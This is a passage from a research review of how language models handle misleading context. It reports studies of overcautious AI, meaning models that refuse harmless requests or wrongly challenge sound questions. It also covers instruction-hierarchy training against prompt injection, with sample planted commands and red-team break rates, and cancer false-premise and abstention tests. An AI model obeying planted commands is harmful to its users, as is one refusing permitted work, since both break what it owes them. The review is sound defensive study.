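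An incorrect average in the paper makes one result look much better than it is. The paper reports a harmonic mean of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents, an improvement of 55 per cent. But the arithmetic mean of the eleven scores is 51.0, and a harmonic mean can't be higher than the arithmetic mean. Recalculated from the same scores, the harmonic mean is 44.7, an improvement of 25 per cent.

The trained models also did better on questions without distractors, so the method has no obvious trade-off. It is less clear that they learned to select passages, because the Llama-based model scored slightly lower on all three tests of answering from documents with the passage reward than with the answer reward alone. Someone must also supply a correct passage for every training question that has one.

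### Ranking speakers by authority

The main training defence against prompt injection is an instruction hierarchy, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2024. It gives the highest priority to the system message from the model's provider, followed by instructions from the application's developer, the user, and the output of tools, including web pages.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Start with every possible response, then go down the ranking:

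allowed after each speaker = allowed responses that also satisfy this speaker, if any exist; otherwise no change

If a user asks which planet has the shortest day and a planted command says to answer "Saturn", no response can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the command. A planted request to add what a group of crows is called conflicts with nothing, so the rule for conflicting instructions, taken literally, would have the model obey it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines prompt injection more broadly, as untrusted content that a model wrongly takes for an active instruction or wrongly allows to override a higher one. Ranking instructions directly addresses overriding, but the model also has to recognise that a web page has no authority to give instructions at all.

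Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to follow the ranking. The tasks were easy, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, so that failures would come from the conflicting messages rather than the difficulty. A second model wrote these messages and revised them as GPT-5-Mini improved. A short program graded each response, which removed the risk of GPT-5-Mini learning to exploit a lenient judge.

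A model can easily score well on such tasks by refusing whenever a password comes up. The researchers therefore added tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and refusing counts as failure. In one, the higher-ranked message contains a password and a note that the password is not confidential.

| Success rate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to higher-ranked instructions (16 tests) | 84.1% | 94.1% |
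| Resists planted commands, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Resists conflicting or planted commands, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Complies when nothing conflicts, tasks like those in training | 79% | 100% |
| Complies when nothing conflicts, TensorTrust | 91% | 90% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Competition mathematics | 93% | 94% |
| Chat replies that beat those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

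The main measured loss was in ordinary chat, where the model won fewer comparisons and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The perfect result on planted commands comes from a fixed set of attacks. People who could revise their attempts and earned bonuses for succeeding still broke 11.7 per cent of the tasks they tried, compared with 36.2 per cent before training. Adding safeguards around the trained model, such as having a second copy rewrite its replies, gave little extra protection against fixed attacks and reduced the model's ability more than the same safeguards had reduced the untrained model's.

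Guo and colleagues also repeated the training without the tasks that penalise needless refusal. The model then kept to higher-ranked instructions slightly more often (95.7 per cent of the time, compared with 94.1 after the full training), but it complied with harmless requests less often (83.1 per cent, compared with 95.0). Its score for helpfulness in sensitive conversations was also lower (61.3 per cent, compared with 77.3).

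### Challenging false premises and admitting ignorance

The questions in Cancer-Myth, Zhu and colleagues' test, contain false beliefs about cancer. In one, an uncle with colorectal cancer believes he will need a colostomy bag forever, and the user asks for advice on his social life. Surgeons can often reconnect the bowel, so a good answer should correct the belief as well as offer support. Language models wrote the questions from a list of 994 myths, and the researchers kept the ones where a model had missed the false belief. Cancer doctors then approved 585 of them.

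None of the 17 models tested fully corrected more than 43 per cent of the false beliefs. GPT-5 corrected 42.1 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.4 and Claude 4 Sonnet 40.0. The rate is probably higher for ordinary patients' questions, because the researchers selected questions that a model had already got wrong. Models newer than these 2025 ones may also do better.

The doctors also found 150 sound questions that models had wrongly flagged as containing a false belief, which can be used to measure false alarms. Zhu and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a cautionary prompt, which an automated search improved by trial and error. The other was an extra agent that watched for false beliefs within a team of cooperating models. The prompt raised the share of false beliefs that Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected from 41 to 88 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on sound questions from 96 to 68 per cent. The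 extra agent raised a GPT-4o team's score on false beliefs from 2 to 81 per cent, but lowered its score on sound questions from 90 to 35 per cent.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common false beliefs are. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients' questions contain one. The prompt would let Gemini correct 88 of them instead of 41, but it would wrongly challenge 288 of the 900 sound questions instead of 36. Each extra correction would come with more than five extra false alarms. Some clinics might still accept this, because a missed chance of treatment is much worse than a needless caution. The estimate is also pessimistic, because the 150 sound questions it is based on look unusually suspicious. Scores on other medical tests also fell by 5 to 15 per cent of their original values.

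A model that doesn't know the answer to a sound question should say so. Training can encourage this with the scoring rule described earlier, which penalises wrong answers but not "I don't know". Suppose a model faces 60 questions on which it has a 90 per cent chance of being right and 40 on which it has a 20 per cent chance. Without a penalty, it should answer them all and will get about 62 right and 38 wrong. With a penalty of 1 point, it should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 50 per cent. It then gets about 54 right and 6 wrong and declines 40, giving up 8 correct answers to avoid 32 wrong ones.

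That favourable trade-off depends on the model knowing which 40 questions are doubtful. If it gave every question the same 62 per cent chance, the penalty would change nothing, and a penalty of 2 points would make it decline all 100. The reward sets the threshold for answering, but the number of correct answers lost for each error avoided depends on how well the model can tell what it knows. Ferrando and colleagues' signals for familiar and unfamiliar names suggest that models have some of this ability.

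Penalising wrong answers caused by distraction could also teach a model to decline when it should learn to read more carefully. "I don't know" isn't a good reply to the uncle's question either, because the model needs to correct something it probably knows is false.

### One dial or better judgement?

The separation measure puts the two best-documented trade-offs on one scale. For hierarchy training, acceptance is the average of the two tests of compliance with harmless requests:

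| Fix | Resists or challenges when it should | Accepts when it should | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautionary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% → 88% | 96% → 68% | 1.5 → 1.6 |
| Extra agent, GPT-4o team | 2% → 81% | 90% → 35% | −0.8 → 0.5 |
| Hierarchy training without refusal penalties | 84.1% → 95.7% | 85% → 83.1% | 2.0 → 2.7 |
| Full hierarchy training | 84.1% → 94.1% | 85% → 95.0% | 2.0 → 3.2 |

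The cautionary prompt made Gemini challenge patients much more often but hardly improved its ability to tell which ones to challenge. The abstract of Zhu and colleagues' paper gives less favourable figures, with 80 per cent of false beliefs corrected and 41 per cent of sound questions wrongly flagged, which would mean that separation fell to 1.1. The extra agent's improvement is hard to interpret, since many of the questions were chosen because GPT-4o had failed them, which makes the starting point artificially low.

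Hierarchy training improved discrimination. Part of the gain in acceptance comes from a test that closely resembles the training tasks, but on TensorTrust acceptance stayed level while resistance rose elsewhere, which is still an improvement. The two versions of the training used the same model and method, so their different results show that the choice of tasks matters. Rewarding resistance alone left the model slightly more prone to needless refusals than before training.

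However, including both kinds of case isn't enough by itself. The automated search for a cautionary prompt used both sound and faulty questions, but the resulting prompt still mostly changed how suspicious the model was overall, not how well it told the two apart. One likely reason is that a prompt can make a model more suspicious without improving its knowledge of oncology. The model also needs a cue that distinguishes the cases. Training can teach a model to use the labels that show who is speaking in every conversation, even if models often go by style instead, but no label marks a patient's belief as false or a user's guess as wrong.

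The cue that a model needs also differs from one failure to the next. This makes separate fixes more plausible, but a single mechanism could still control how much context influences the model. Guo and colleagues looked for side effects using science and mathematics tests that contain no documents, so their results can't show whether a model that has learned to ignore instructions in a web page has also become less likely to accept the facts in it.
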